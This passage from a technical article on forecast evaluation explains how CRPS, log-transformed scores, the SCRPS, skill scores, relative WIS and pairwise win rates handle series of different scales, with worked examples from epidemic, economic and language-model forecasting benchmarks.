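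Other metrics divide only once for a whole dataset. The "scaled CRPS" in *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) is the sum of the CRPS values over all series and dates, divided by the sum of the absolute outcomes. Both models' totals are divided by the same number, so the models rank exactly as they do on the plain average. In the ten-series example, model B would still win. The paper's version of MASE also pools all the series, and it divides by the naive forecast's error on the outcomes being forecast. The usual version divides each series' error by the naive forecast's error on that series' past values.

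A survey, *Diffusion Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), gives a similar formula for forecasts of several variables. The formula adds up the CRPS of all the variables before dividing by their total magnitude, so a variable with values a thousand times as large still contributes about a thousand times as much if its relative errors are similar. Contrary to the survey's claim, this does not keep variables with larger magnitudes from dominating the average within a forecast. The division does stop one dataset from dominating another when an analyst averages the ratios over datasets. Each dataset's weight then depends on its outcomes, which can again distort the best report, although usually only slightly if the dataset is large and no single source of uncertainty affects all of it.

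Williams and colleagues designed their own factor to avoid dividing by the outcomes being scored. They could generate many versions of each task, so they took 25 that were not in the benchmark, measured the range of the outcomes in each forecast window, and divided by the average range:

c = (1/25) Σ (highest outcome − lowest outcome).

Another advantage of the range over the mean is that it does not change when a constant is added to the whole series. Some tasks have constant or nearly constant outcomes, so the range of the scored window itself would be useless as a divisor.

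This factor would meet the condition for propriety if the 25 extra versions were independent of the scored ones. Some may overlap in time or be correlated with the scored versions, so Williams and colleagues do not claim that their score strictly meets the definition. They describe the departure as minor and much smaller than the one caused by dividing by the mean absolute outcome. This seems right, because a factor averaged over 25 windows can depend only weakly on any single outcome. The cap of 5 for severe failures is a separate departure from the definition.

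The details of such a factor can get lost when other researchers adopt it. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the official version of the score but defines its factor as the range of the outcomes "averaged over the task's instances". A reader who took "instances" to mean the five scored versions of each task would compute a factor that depends on the outcomes it is supposed to scale.

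### Scoring logarithms instead of the original values

An analyst can also transform both the forecast and the outcome and then apply an ordinary score. Pic and colleagues prove that the resulting score is proper for any fixed transformation, provided that the original score is proper for the transformed forecasts. For example, if the outcome follows G, a forecaster who reports G also implicitly reports the correct distribution for the outcome's logarithm, so no other report can have a better expected score. If the transformation always keeps different values different, as the logarithm does, a strictly proper score stays strictly proper.

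Logarithms are easy to apply to quantile forecasts. The 95% quantile of log y is the logarithm of the 95% quantile of y, so the analyst only has to take the logarithm of each submitted quantile. If a forecast is given as random draws, the analyst takes the logarithm of each draw.

On the log scale, the width of an interval from l to u is log u − log l = log(u/l), which depends only on the ratio of its ends. Multiplying the forecast and outcome by the same number therefore leaves the interval score, the WIS and the CRPS unchanged. For a single-point forecast m of an outcome y, the CRPS is |log(m/y)|. An error of 10% gives a CRPS of about 0.1. Forecasts of half and double the outcome both score 0.69, although their ordinary percentage errors are 50% and 100%.

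Bosse and colleagues recommend transforming epidemic forecasts before scoring them. They note that forecasters in finance, macroeconomics, hydrology and meteorology already often work with transformed quantities, usually to make their predictions more accurate. Logarithms suit epidemics because infections tend to grow or shrink by a proportion each week. If 100 people were infected last week, a forecast of 150 for this week implies growth of 50%. If 200 people are infected instead, the error on the log scale is log(200/150), which is also the error in the forecast growth rate when growth is measured in logarithms.

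A relative error in this sense is measured against the level of the outcome, not its uncertainty, so taking logarithms puts series on a common scale only if their spread is proportional to their level. If all ten series in the earlier example had a mean of 10,000, the standard deviations on the log scale would be about 0.0001 for the nine small series and 0.1 for the large one, and the large series would still dominate.

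Logarithms can also give too much weight to small numbers. A Poisson count with mean 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 32, or 3% of its mean, while one with mean 10 has a standard deviation of about 3, or 32% of its mean. The smaller count is therefore roughly ten times as uncertain on the log scale, and its scores dominate the average. The square root works better for such counts, because the standard deviation of the square root is about ½ unless the mean is very small. In the European COVID-19 forecasts, the WIS grew more nearly in proportion to the median than it would for Poisson counts. For cases two weeks ahead, its rate of growth implies that scores on the log scale would fall by roughly a quarter for each tenfold increase in the median.

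Zeros are a problem for the log transformation because log 0 is minus infinity. A weekly count of zero, or a prediction interval with a lower bound of zero, would produce an infinite score. Bosse and colleagues therefore used log(x + 1), which works for counts but leaves the scores partly dependent on scale.

| Point forecast and outcome | Absolute error | Error in log x | Error in log(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
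| 200 and 400 deaths | 200 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 and 4 deaths | 2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 0 deaths and 1 death | 1 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 thousand deaths | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.15 |

Adding 1 barely matters for large counts, but it reduces the penalty for errors in small ones. It also makes the score depend on units again, as the first and last rows show for the same forecast and outcome. An analyst who adds a constant has to choose it before seeing the outcomes and should check whether other constants change the ranking. Quantities that can be negative, such as profits or temperatures in Celsius, need a different transformation.

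### An example with language models

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, used logarithms to compare answers of very different sizes. They asked 11 language models 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles, whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The questions ranged from the year's silver supply shortfall to the death toll of a plane crash. Each model gave a 90% prediction interval, and in the main test it could first search about 320,000 earlier news articles.

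Their score is the interval score of the logarithms, averaged over the questions:

log u − log l + 20 (log l − log y) 1{y < l} + 20 (log y − log u) 1{y > u}.

The shortfall in silver was 117.6 million ounces. An interval from 100 to 150 million would contain this value and score log 1.5, or 0.41. If the shortfall had been 300 million ounces, twice the upper end, a penalty of 20 × log 2, or 13.9, would raise the score to 14.3.

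All 11 models were overconfident. The intervals of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained 79.1% of the answers, and those of the weakest, DeepSeek v3.2, contained 61.5%. Coverage and the log interval score did not always rank the models in the same order. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6% against 75.3%) but a clearly better score.

The score improved when the researchers told the models what confidence level to aim for. Without that instruction, GPT-5.4 had 68.2% coverage and a score of 11.44. When the prompt asked for a 90% interval, coverage rose to 75.3% and the score fell to 7.32. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by a similar amount, from 10.71 to 7.00.

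Taking logarithms penalizes a given relative error equally at every magnitude, but the models made larger relative errors on very large numbers, so those questions still had more influence on the average. Qin and Andriushchenko write that logarithms keep any one range of magnitudes from having a disproportionate influence, which their results only partly support. Scores were best for answers between 1 and 10 and between 100 and 1,000. For the largest answers, most models' scores were worse, exceeding 10, and Gemini 3 Pro's reached 23.7. Several models also did worse on answers between 0 and 1.

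Some of this extra weight is justified, because the models were worse at those questions. Coverage was above 80% for most models on answers between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most on answers above 100,000. But the researchers grouped the questions by their actual answers, which can make even perfect forecasts look overconfident in the highest group, because an unexpectedly high answer is more likely both to be in that group and to be above its interval. This probably explains only a small part of the decline, since most of the groups span a factor of ten.

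A few large mistakes may matter too. A model that answers in thousands when the question asks for single units is wrong by a factor of 1,000, which adds about 138 to its score for that question, as much as GPT-5.4's total score on 19 average questions. The formula is also undefined when an answer or an interval endpoint is zero or negative, and Qin and Andriushchenko do not explain how they handled such cases.

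### Scores that adjust to each forecast

The log score is locally scale invariant, so it needs neither a scaling factor nor a transformation. But it requires a density, and many weather and epidemic forecasts exist only as simulated outcomes or quantiles. Pic and colleagues add that the log score is sensitive to outliers, so a forecasting model tuned to minimize it may produce distributions that are too wide.

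Bolin and Wallin designed the scaled CRPS, or SCRPS, to avoid the need for a density. It is a different score from the pooled "scaled CRPS" described above. With lower scores better, its formula is

SCRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. These are the same two average distances that appear in the CRPS, so the score is as easy to compute from simulated outcomes. The first term is the distance from the forecast to the outcome, measured in units of the forecast's own spread. The second term charges the forecaster for a wide distribution.

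If the first term were used alone, a forecaster could always improve the expected score by widening the forecast. For a normal forecast with the right mean and k times the true standard deviation, the term's expected value is √((1 + k²)/2)/k. This is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0.79 for one twice as wide, and approaches 0.71 as the width grows without limit. The logarithm adds ½ log k, which outweighs this gain. With both terms, the penalty is 0.003 when the forecast is 10% too wide and 0.137 when it is twice as wide as it should be, whatever the scale of the series. In the ten-series example, model A has a total penalty of 0.003 and model B has 1.23.

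Bolin and Wallin prove in two steps that the score is proper. Let e(F) be the expected CRPS of a forecast F when outcomes really follow F, which is half of E|X − X′|. Apart from constants that do not affect the ranking, the SCRPS is then

CRPS(F, y) / e(F) + log e(F).

Suppose outcomes follow G. Because the CRPS is proper, the expected CRPS of any forecast F is at least e(G), so the expected value of this expression is at least e(G)/e(F) + log e(F). The function c/x + log x has its minimum at x = c, so this bound is lowest when e(F) = e(G), where it equals 1 + log e(G). That is the expected score of G itself, so no other forecast has a lower expected score. The scaled version is also strictly proper because the CRPS is strictly proper.

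The divisor in the SCRPS depends on the forecast, which would normally break the condition for scaling factors, but the logarithm compensates. The score therefore needs no past data and adjusts to each forecast separately, so it can handle a series with calm and turbulent periods, for which a single scaling factor is not enough. In Bolin and Wallin's data on pedestrians in Stockholm, excluding the busiest streets changed the average SCRPS much less than the average CRPS.

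The scaled CRPS is undefined for a forecast with zero spread, such as when every run of a weather model predicts no rain. It therefore can't be used to compare a single-number forecast with a probabilistic one, whereas the CRPS can. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant γ to E|X − X′| inside the logarithm from which they derive the score, which keeps the score finite and proper. But the score then depends on γ. Because γ is in the units of the outcome, the score also depends somewhat on scale when a forecast's spread is not much larger than γ, as happens when 1 is added before taking logarithms.

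The other main weakness of the scaled CRPS (SCRPS) is its sensitivity to outliers. The score grows in proportion to the distance between forecast and outcome, divided by the forecast's spread, so a very narrow forecast that misses can dominate the average. A normal forecast with a standard deviation of 0.01 that misses by 1 has an SCRPS of about 86, while a perfect forecast for a series with a standard deviation of 1 averages about 1.06.

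Bolin and Wallin also construct a robust version that stops counting distance beyond a chosen limit. They tested it on their simulated spatial data after adding a large random error to one observation. The outlier made every score more likely to choose the wrong model, but the robust versions reduced the effect. But the limit is in the units of the outcome and is the same for every observation. In the ten-series example, a limit suited to the large series would never take effect on the small ones, and a limit suited to the small ones would ignore most of the differences between forecasts for the large one. Bolin and Wallin suggest basing the limit on a reference forecast, but consider that problematic too, and know of no proper score that protects against outliers at every scale.

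## What do score ratios against a baseline or a rival correct?

An analyst can also divide a model's average score by another model's average score on the same outcomes. Both averages are in the same units, so the units cancel. The second model may be a rival or a simple baseline, such as a seasonal naive forecast. One minus the ratio is the skill score:

skill score = 1 − (model's mean score) / (baseline's mean score).

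If a model averages 3 and the baseline averages 4, the ratio is 0.75 and the skill score is 0.25. A skill score of zero means the two did equally well, and a negative score means the model did worse. The ratio may also remove differences in scale between series, depending on whether the analyst divides before or after averaging across them.

### Dividing before or after averaging

In the ten-series example, model A is 14% better than model B on nine small series and 0.24% worse on one large series. Dividing A's mean CRPS over all ten series by B's gives 57.06/57.01, or about 1.001, so A looks slightly worse. Dividing series by series gives ten ratios, 0.860 for each small series and 1.002 for the large one. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is 0.874, so A looks about 13% better. Recording the large series in thousands lowers the ratio of the means to 0.873 but doesn't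 change the geometric mean of the ratios.

The ratio of the means is itself a weighted average of the ten ratios. With aᵢ and bᵢ for the two models' scores on series i,

Σaᵢ / Σbᵢ = Σ wᵢ (aᵢ/bᵢ), where wᵢ = bᵢ / Σbᵢ.

Each series therefore counts in proportion to B's score on it, and the large series has 99% of the weight. Only the second method, which divides before averaging, removes the effect of scale.

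Published skill scores often use the first method. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, compared two versions of a model of the American economy, one with fixed parameters and one whose parameters change over time. Over all variables and horizons, the second version improved the distribution forecasts by about 6.2%. They added up the scores for output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate before dividing, so the variables and horizons with the largest errors influenced this figure most.

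*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to estimate 178 statistics from public datasets, such as average cholesterol in a group of American adults. It compares their answers with a baseline computed from five randomly sampled records, and presents the ratio of the scores as a way to interpret errors in different units. But the formula averages the CRPS over all the statistics in a dataset before dividing, so although the ratio has no units, a statistic with values in the hundreds can still far outweigh a proportion between 0 and 1.

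### Relative WIS and missing forecasts

Forecast hubs have another reason to use ratios. Teams join late, skip weeks or cover only some states, so their average scores refer to different targets. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, describe the measure that the American hub used, called relative WIS. The calculation has four steps:

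1. For each pair of models, keep only the locations and dates that both models forecast.
2. Divide the first model's mean WIS on these shared targets by the second model's.
3. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios to all the models, including the ratio of 1 to itself.
4. Divide each model's result by the baseline's result.

The baseline then has a relative WIS of 1, and lower values are better. The hub's baseline takes the latest weekly count as its median and bases its uncertainty on past week-to-week changes. Bosse and colleagues, whose software computes the measure, call step 2 a "pairwise tournament" and leave out pairs of models with no shared targets. They advise comparing only models that submitted at least half of the forecasts. Any two models that each cover more than half of the targets share some.

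Suppose a baseline and two models forecast deaths over two quiet weeks and two surge weeks, and model B skips the surge.

| | WIS in each quiet week | WIS in each surge week | Mean WIS | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 100 | 55 | 1.00 |
| Model A | 8 | 80 | 44 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 9 | missing | 9 | 0.90 |

Model B has by far the lowest mean WIS because it forecast only the easy weeks. On shared targets, the ratio of A to the baseline is 44/55 = 0.80, that of B to the baseline is 9/10 = 0.90, and that of A to B is 8/9 = 0.89. Step 3 gives A the cube root of 1 × 0.80 × 0.89, which is 0.893, and gives 1.004 for B and 1.116 for the baseline. Dividing by 1.116 gives the last column, where A has the best score.

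The correction works here because A's advantage over the baseline is the same in quiet and surge weeks. Now suppose A scores 10 in each quiet week, no better than the baseline, and still 80 in each surge week. Its relative WIS becomes 0.87 and B's becomes 0.84, so B moves ahead. If B had also forecast the surge weeks and scored 100 in each, like the baseline, A would have had 0.82 and B 0.99. Relative WIS adjusts for the difficulty of the weeks a team skipped, but not for how well the team would have done in them, so a team can still gain by skipping weeks in which it expects to do badly.

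A model's standing can also change quickly. In July 2021, only one model in the American hub predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had the best relative WIS for cases by a wide margin. A few weeks later, it had the worst relative WIS because it was still predicting growth as the wave receded. This mattered because Ray and colleagues used relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks to weight the models in some of their combined forecasts.

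If no forecasts are missing, the tournament has no effect on the result. With W for a model's mean WIS over all targets, step 3 gives model m

θₘ = Wₘ / (W₁ × W₂ × … × W_M)^(1/M).

The denominator is the same for every model, so it cancels in step 4, leaving Wₘ divided by the baseline's W. This is a ratio of means, and large locations dominate it just as they dominate the average WIS. The geometric mean in step 3 is taken over rival models, not locations, so it doesn't reduce the influence of large locations. To give small states more weight, analysts have to transform the counts before scoring, for example by taking logarithms, or compute a separate relative WIS for each location.

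Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *EpiFlow*, took the second approach. They tested whether measurements of the coronavirus in wastewater improve forecasts of hospital admissions in Virginia, and reported relative WIS by health region. The baseline was ARIMA, a standard time series model, here using only past admissions. A model that added smoothed wastewater data improved on the baseline most consistently across regions. Reporting each region separately keeps the largest region's scores from obscuring the others, although weeks with many admissions still count most within a region.

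Whether a model's relative WIS falls below 1 also depends on how good the baseline is. In surge periods, ARIMA's 95% intervals for admissions four weeks ahead contained 43% of the outcomes. The wastewater model's intervals contained 66%, which is much better but still far below 95%.

### Why benchmarks average ratios geometrically

Suppose model A's score is half of model B's on one series and twice B's on another. The arithmetic mean of A's ratios to B is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, so A looks 25% worse than B. But B's ratios to A are 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, so B looks 25% worse than A. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions, because 0.5 × 2 = 1.

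The geometric mean also keeps the ranking independent of the baseline. If rᵢ is the baseline's score on series i, dividing A's geometric mean ratio by B's gives

[Π (aᵢ/rᵢ)]^(1/n) / [Π (bᵢ/rᵢ)]^(1/n) = [Π (aᵢ/bᵢ)]^(1/n),

and the baseline drops out. With arithmetic means it does not. In the example with two series, using A as the baseline makes A the better model and using B makes B the better one.

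The fev-bench benchmark compares models with a seasonal naive baseline on 100 tasks, each a dataset with a fixed horizon and metric. Shchur and colleagues compute a model's skill score as one minus the geometric mean of the ratios of its errors to the baseline's, after limiting each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, they substitute the baseline's error, so the ratio for that task is 1. Relative WIS would instead leave out the missing forecasts.

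The limits prevent one task from deciding the result. A single error of zero would make the geometric mean zero and the skill score a perfect 1, however badly the model did on the other 99 tasks. Even a ratio of 0.0001 on one task, with all the others at 1, would produce a skill score of 9%. The limit reduces this to 4.5%, which is still a lot for one task.

The opposite problem arises when the baseline's error is close to zero, as it often is for the rarely sold spare part from the previous section. Suppose a model has a ratio of 0.8 on nine series, but on the tenth the baseline scores 0.01 and the model scores 0.5, a ratio of 50. The arithmetic mean of the ten ratios is 5.7 and the geometric mean is 1.21, so the model ranks below the baseline on both, despite being 20% better on nine series. The geometric mean reduces the influence of the tenth series without removing it, and limiting ratios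 to 100 has no effect because none is that large.

With clipping, however, the ranking is independent of the baseline only while all ratios stay within the limits, as Shchur and colleagues note. Two models with ratios below 0.01 on a task count as equal there, even if one has ten times the error of the other and a stronger baseline would separate them.

### Are skill scores proper?

Bolin and Wallin acknowledge that a skill score could deal with varying predictability if the reference forecast reflects it, but they object that skill scores are in general improper, even when the underlying score is proper. The baseline's score depends on the outcome, so scaling by it has the same problem as scaling by any other factor that depends on the outcome.

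Suppose climatology gives rain a probability of 0.2, and a forecaster believes that today's chance is 0.5. Climatology's Brier score will be 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it does not. If the analyst divides the forecaster's score by climatology's score for the day, the expected ratio for a report of p is

0.5 (1 − p)² / 0.64 + 0.5 p² / 0.04.

This is lowest at p = 0.06. The forecaster should say that rain is very unlikely, because an error on a dry day counts 16 times as much as an equal error on a wet one.

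Pooling many independent days nearly removes this incentive, as it does with other factors that depend on the outcomes. The pooled ratio is still not exactly proper, because with 100 days like this one the best report is about 0.496. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) describes a remedy that the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1994. Winkler's method replaces climatology's average score in the denominator with a separate weight for each forecast, which depends on the forecast and the climatological probability but not on the outcome.

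Pohle and colleagues defend skill scores by defining them with expected scores instead of sample averages. The baseline's expected score is a fixed number that the forecaster cannot influence, so dividing by it leaves the ranking and the incentive to report honestly unchanged. They also prove that, under standard assumptions about the scores, the sample skill score approaches the expected-score version as the evaluation period grows. This defense is compatible with the objection, which is about ratios computed from a few outcomes.

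The defense extends to a geometric mean over series, since an honest forecast has the lowest expected score on each series, but it requires many outcomes per series. With only one outcome per series, a geometric mean of Brier score ratios rewards certainty without limit, because a forecaster who declares that rain is certain may score exactly zero, and one zero makes the whole mean zero. Benchmarks that average scores over many series and dates within each task are much less exposed to this problem.

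### Bias in short samples

A ratio can also be biased when both forecasts are fixed and nobody is trying to game it. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) gives an example with two point forecasters whose errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero. They are equally good, so the skill score should be zero. But over N outcomes, the expected ratio of their mean squared errors is N/(N − 2), so the expected skill score is −2/(N − 2). This is −25% with 10 outcomes and −2% with 100. Either forecaster looks worse on average when the other is the baseline, because a baseline mean squared error below its expected value raises the ratio more than one equally far above it lowers the ratio.

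Wheatcroft found the same kind of bias in simulations of equally good probability forecasts, under both the Brier score and the log score. He warns that significance tests on skill scores would therefore too often show the baseline to be better, and recommends using the difference between the two average scores, which is unbiased.

This is good advice for one series, but averaging CRPS differences over series of different scale brings back the problem of scale. A geometric mean of the ratios avoids both problems in Wheatcroft's example. Swapping the two forecasters reverses the sign of the logarithm of their score ratio, so if they have the same error distribution, the logarithm averages zero at any sample size, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. An arithmetic mean of the ratios over thousands of series with 10 outcomes each would settle at 1.25.

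The geometric mean has a different bias, which favors the model with more erratic scores. Suppose one model scores 1 on every series, and another scores 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. Their expected scores are equal, but the geometric mean of the second model's ratios to the first approaches 0.87, so the second model looks 13% better. Averaging each model's scores over more outcomes per series before taking the ratio shrinks this advantage.

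Pohle and colleagues exclude the log score from skill scores because its expected value can be negative or zero. Even when the expected value is positive, the skill score depends on the units. Against the seasonal forecaster, the daily temperature forecaster from the first section has a skill score of 17% in Celsius but 14% in Fahrenheit, because the change of units adds the same constant to both log scores. The difference between the log scores does not change, and Wheatcroft points out that it measures the information gained from using one forecast instead of the other.

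### The size of a difference

The main advantage of a ratio over a count of wins is that it measures how much better a model is. In the ten-series example, A has the better expected score on nine series. If B's distributions for the small series were 1% too wide instead of twice the correct width, A would still be ahead on those nine. But the geometric mean of the ratios would rise from 0.874 to 1.0002, because A's error on the large series would outweigh B's negligible errors on the other nine.

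Renda and colleagues found that, on health statistics, estimates from OpenAI's o4-mini were closer to the truth than the five-record baseline 74% of the time, but its average CRPS was 17% higher than the baseline's. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the win rate uses only the center of each distribution and the average CRPS pools statistics in different units. Still, the researchers found a similar pattern in the average errors, where some models often beat the baseline but missed by more overall.

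Wheatcroft objects that a skill score of 100% would require knowing every outcome in advance, which is usually impossible. In the temperature example, a forecaster who issues each day's true distribution has a skill score of only 39% against the seasonal forecast. Where the weather changes less predictably from day to day, the same perfect forecaster might reach 10%. A ratio to a baseline therefore removes a series' units but not the limits on its predictability, so a low skill score can mean either a poor model or a series on which little improvement is possible.

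## How does a pairwise win rate avoid the problem of scale?

Instead of rescaling scores before averaging them, an analyst can compare two models one observation at a time and count how often each has the lower score. The share of comparisons that a model wins is its pairwise win rate. With aᵢ and bᵢ for the scores of models A and B on observation i, and n observations,

W(A, B) = (1/n) Σ [ 1{aᵢ < bᵢ} + ½ · 1{aᵢ = bᵢ} ].

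A tie counts as half a win for each model, so the two models' win rates add up to 100%. A win rate of 50% means neither model wins more often.

Suppose two models forecast five quantities, each in its own unit:

| Quantity | CRPS of A | CRPS of B | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hospital admissions | 900 | 640 | 0 |
| Afternoon temperature, °C | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| River flow, cubic metres per second | 18 | 24 | 1 |
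| Unemployment rate, percentage points | 0.12 | 0.12 | ½ |
| Daily sales of one product | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 |

Model A has 3.5 wins out of 5, a win rate of 70%, and B has 30%. The plain average of the five scores favors B, with 133.4 against A's 184.0, because of the hospital admissions. If the analyst records admissions in thousands, the averages become 4.2 for A and 5.5 for B, and A moves ahead. A's win rate stays at 70%, because B still has the lower score on admissions, 0.64 against 0.90.

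### Why the units do not matter

Both models forecast the same outcome in the same unit, so a change of unit multiplies both scores by the same positive number c. If aᵢ is less than bᵢ, then c·aᵢ is less than c·bᵢ, so the winner stays the same, even if c differs between observations. Applying any strictly increasing function, such as a square root or a logarithm, to both scores also preserves their order. So does adding the same constant to both, which is what a change of unit does to the log score.

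A win rate over single observations therefore needs no scaling factor. Dividing both scores by the size of the outcome makes an average score improper, but it does not change which forecast wins. Series with a past error close to zero also cannot dominate a win rate. The rarely sold spare part has a scaled error of about 150, which could decide an average, but it counts as one loss at most.

The invariance covers changes to the two scores, but not changes to the forecasts before scoring. Suppose the outcome is 100 and two models give single-number forecasts of 50 and 190. The forecast of 50 has the smaller absolute error, 50 against 90, but on the log scale the forecast of 190 has the smaller error, 0.64 against 0.69. The scaled CRPS can also change the winner, because it divides each model's score by the spread of that model's own forecast. A cap on the score turns a win into a tie when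 both models reach it.

Forecasters compared methods by counting wins long before they scored whole distributions. In the M-Competition, run on 1,001 series and published in 1982, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues reported both average errors and how often one method had a smaller error than another. The second measure became known as "percent better", and it often compared a method with a naive forecast. The pairwise win rate applies the same count to scores such as the CRPS and the WIS.

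### What counts as one contest

The unit of comparison can be a single observation, a whole series or a task containing many series. The choice can reverse the result, as it does in the ten-series example. Model A is better on the nine small series, where model B's forecasts are too wide, and B is slightly better on the large one.

| Unit of comparison | Model A's win rate |
|---|---|
| One observation | 73% |
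| One series, with CRPS averaged over many observations | 90% |
| All ten series as one task, with raw CRPS averaged | 0% |
| All ten series as one task, with each CRPS first divided by the series' standard deviation | 100% |

On a single observation of a small series, A wins about 77% of the time. B wins when the outcome is more than about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean, because its wide forecast then has the lower CRPS. On the large series A wins about 38% of the time, so its overall win rate is 73%. Averaging scores over many observations of each series before comparing them removes most of the effect of chance, so A wins all nine small series and loses the large one.

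If the analyst treats the ten series as one task and averages their raw scores, there is only one comparison, and B wins it because of the large series. The win rate removes differences in scale between tasks, but not between series whose raw scores were averaged within a task.

This matters for forecasting benchmarks, where each contest between two models often covers a whole task. In fev-bench, the benchmark of 100 tasks, a single task can contain 30,490 series of retail sales or combine 51 macroeconomic indicators. Shchur and colleagues score each task with the scaled quantile loss, which divides the loss on each series by the error of a naive forecast on that series' past data. Most benchmarks instead use the weighted quantile loss, which, like the pooled "scaled CRPS" described earlier, ranks models in the same order as a plain average of their raw scores. If the ten series formed one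 task, B would win under the weighted loss and A under the scaled loss.

Even when each series is scaled, a few extreme errors can still decide which model wins a task. Each fev-bench task also averages over up to 20 forecast dates, so a model can lose a task because of one very bad date when it would have won on the other 19.

### Ties, failed runs and missing forecasts

Ties are rare when scores are continuous, but how they are counted can change the win rate. In the five-observation example, dropping the tie would raise A's win rate from 70% to 75%, and counting it as a loss would lower it to 60%. Ties are usually counted as half a win because this treats the two models alike and keeps every observation in the count.

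Some ties come from a benchmark's rules. Fev-bench assigns the baseline's error to any model that fails on a task, so that model ties with the baseline, loses to every model that did better than the baseline, and beats every model that did worse.

Shchur and colleagues also adjust for models that were trained on data in the benchmark. On the affected tasks, they replace the model's result with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model with no such overlap. They do this for Moirai-2.0 on 28 of the 100 tasks, so it ties with Chronos-Bolt on those 28. Because a tie counts as half a win, Moirai-2.0's win rate against Chronos-Bolt must be between 14% and 86%, whatever happens on the other 72 tasks.

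Leaving out the affected tasks for one model would mean comparing models on different tasks, while leaving them out for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new submission. Shchur and colleagues checked the effect of their rule by removing Moirai-2.0 and the 10 tasks on which any other model's result had been replaced. The ranking of the remaining models did not change.

Missing forecasts are a bigger problem in a live benchmark, where models join at different times. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a live benchmark with 17 datasets from 15 public sources, on subjects such as river flow, shared bicycles and bitcoin prices. Models must issue forecasts before the outcomes exist, and a new model gets no score for outcomes from before it joined.

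LiveHouse-TS compares each pair of models only on the forecasting rounds that both completed. A pair needs at least 30 shared rounds, from at least 5 datasets and spanning at least 7 days. If it falls short, the benchmark leaves the pair out of both models' averages. Counting it as a 50% win rate would pull a newcomer's average toward 50% without any evidence about that model. The benchmark lists a model as provisional if it has fewer than three eligible opponents.

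In fev-bench, a model whose run fails loses whatever advantage it would have had over the baseline, whereas in LiveHouse-TS an invalid forecast only removes that round from the model's comparisons. A model that tends to fail on rounds it would have lost therefore gains from failing in LiveHouse-TS, just as a team can improve its relative WIS by skipping weeks when it expects to do badly.

### How much each contest should count

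A plain win rate gives every contest the same weight, which favors whatever the data contain most of. An hourly source produces many more rounds than a daily one. Wen and colleagues therefore compute a win rate within each dataset and then average over datasets:

W(A, B) = (1/D) Σ W_d(A, B), summed over the D shared datasets.

Suppose a model wins 27 of 90 rounds (30%) from an hourly source and 8 of 10 (80%) from a daily one. Pooling the rounds gives a win rate of 35%, while averaging the two sources' win rates gives 55%. Averaging by source keeps the hourly source from dominating, but each daily round then counts nine times as much as an hourly one, so a few lucky daily rounds can change the result considerably.

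Every task in fev-bench has equal weight, although 26 of its datasets concern energy and only 5 concern nature. Shchur and colleagues recomputed the results with equal total weight for each of seven domains, and again for each of six groups of sampling frequencies. They describe the rankings as nearly identical, and the top three models keep their places, but some lower-ranked models change order. Giving equal weight to each frequency group instead of each task lowered the average win rate of TFT, a neural network, from 51.4% to 45.5%, and raised that of an ensemble of classical statistical methods from 45.5% to 52.7%.

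A health agency that cares more about large outbreaks can give them more weight when it counts wins. The agency then chooses the weights openly, whereas in an average CRPS they depend on the units and uncertainty of each series.

### The winner depends on the score

A pairwise win rate does not depend on the scale of the series, but it still depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the afternoon temperature turns out to be 22°C. Forecasts P and Q are both normal distributions. P has mean 20°C and standard deviation 1°C, and Q has mean 25°C and standard deviation 2°C.

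| | Forecast P | Forecast Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% interval | 18.4 to 21.6 | 21.7 to 28.3 | |
| CRPS | 1.45 | 1.99 | P |
| Interval score | 10.4 | 6.6 | Q |
| Log score | 2.92 | 2.74 | Q |

P wins on the CRPS because most of its probability was closer to 22°C than Q's. But the outcome was just inside Q's 90% interval and just outside P's, which adds a penalty of 7.1 to P's interval score. Over many days like this one, P would win every day on the CRPS and lose every day on the interval score.

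Published win rates also depend on the score used. In fev-bench, TFT has a higher average win rate than CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, under the scaled quantile loss (51.4% versus 34.4%). Under the MASE, which scores only point forecasts, CatBoost has the higher rate (52.4% versus 45.7%).

The differences in LiveHouse-TS are even larger. On the 10 datasets with the most reliable data, TimesFM-2.5, a pretrained model from Google, won 79% of its comparisons on root mean squared error but only 26% on CRPS. Moirai-2.0 won 66% on root mean squared error and 88% on CRPS. Some of this may come from how the benchmark builds distributions. LiveHouse-TS describes treating a point forecast as a distribution with no spread in one place and adding spread based on past errors in another. These two treatments can produce different CRPS winners from the same point forecasts.

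For their historical ranking, Wen and colleagues give a model half a point in each round for a lower mean squared error and half a point for a lower CRPS. A model with the better central forecast but the worse distribution therefore ties, and the combined win rate doesn't show whether a model is better at central forecasts or at distributions.

The same benchmark also has two different leaders on the CRPS alone. Moirai-2.0 has the highest win rate when models are compared on each dataset's average score, with Chronos-2, a pretrained model from Amazon, far behind at 43%. When models are compared on each round, Chronos-2 leads with 63.4%, against 54.6% for Moirai-2.0. The unit of comparison may explain part of the reversal, but the period and the set of opponents also differ, so these results do not isolate its effect.

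### Win rates in fev-bench

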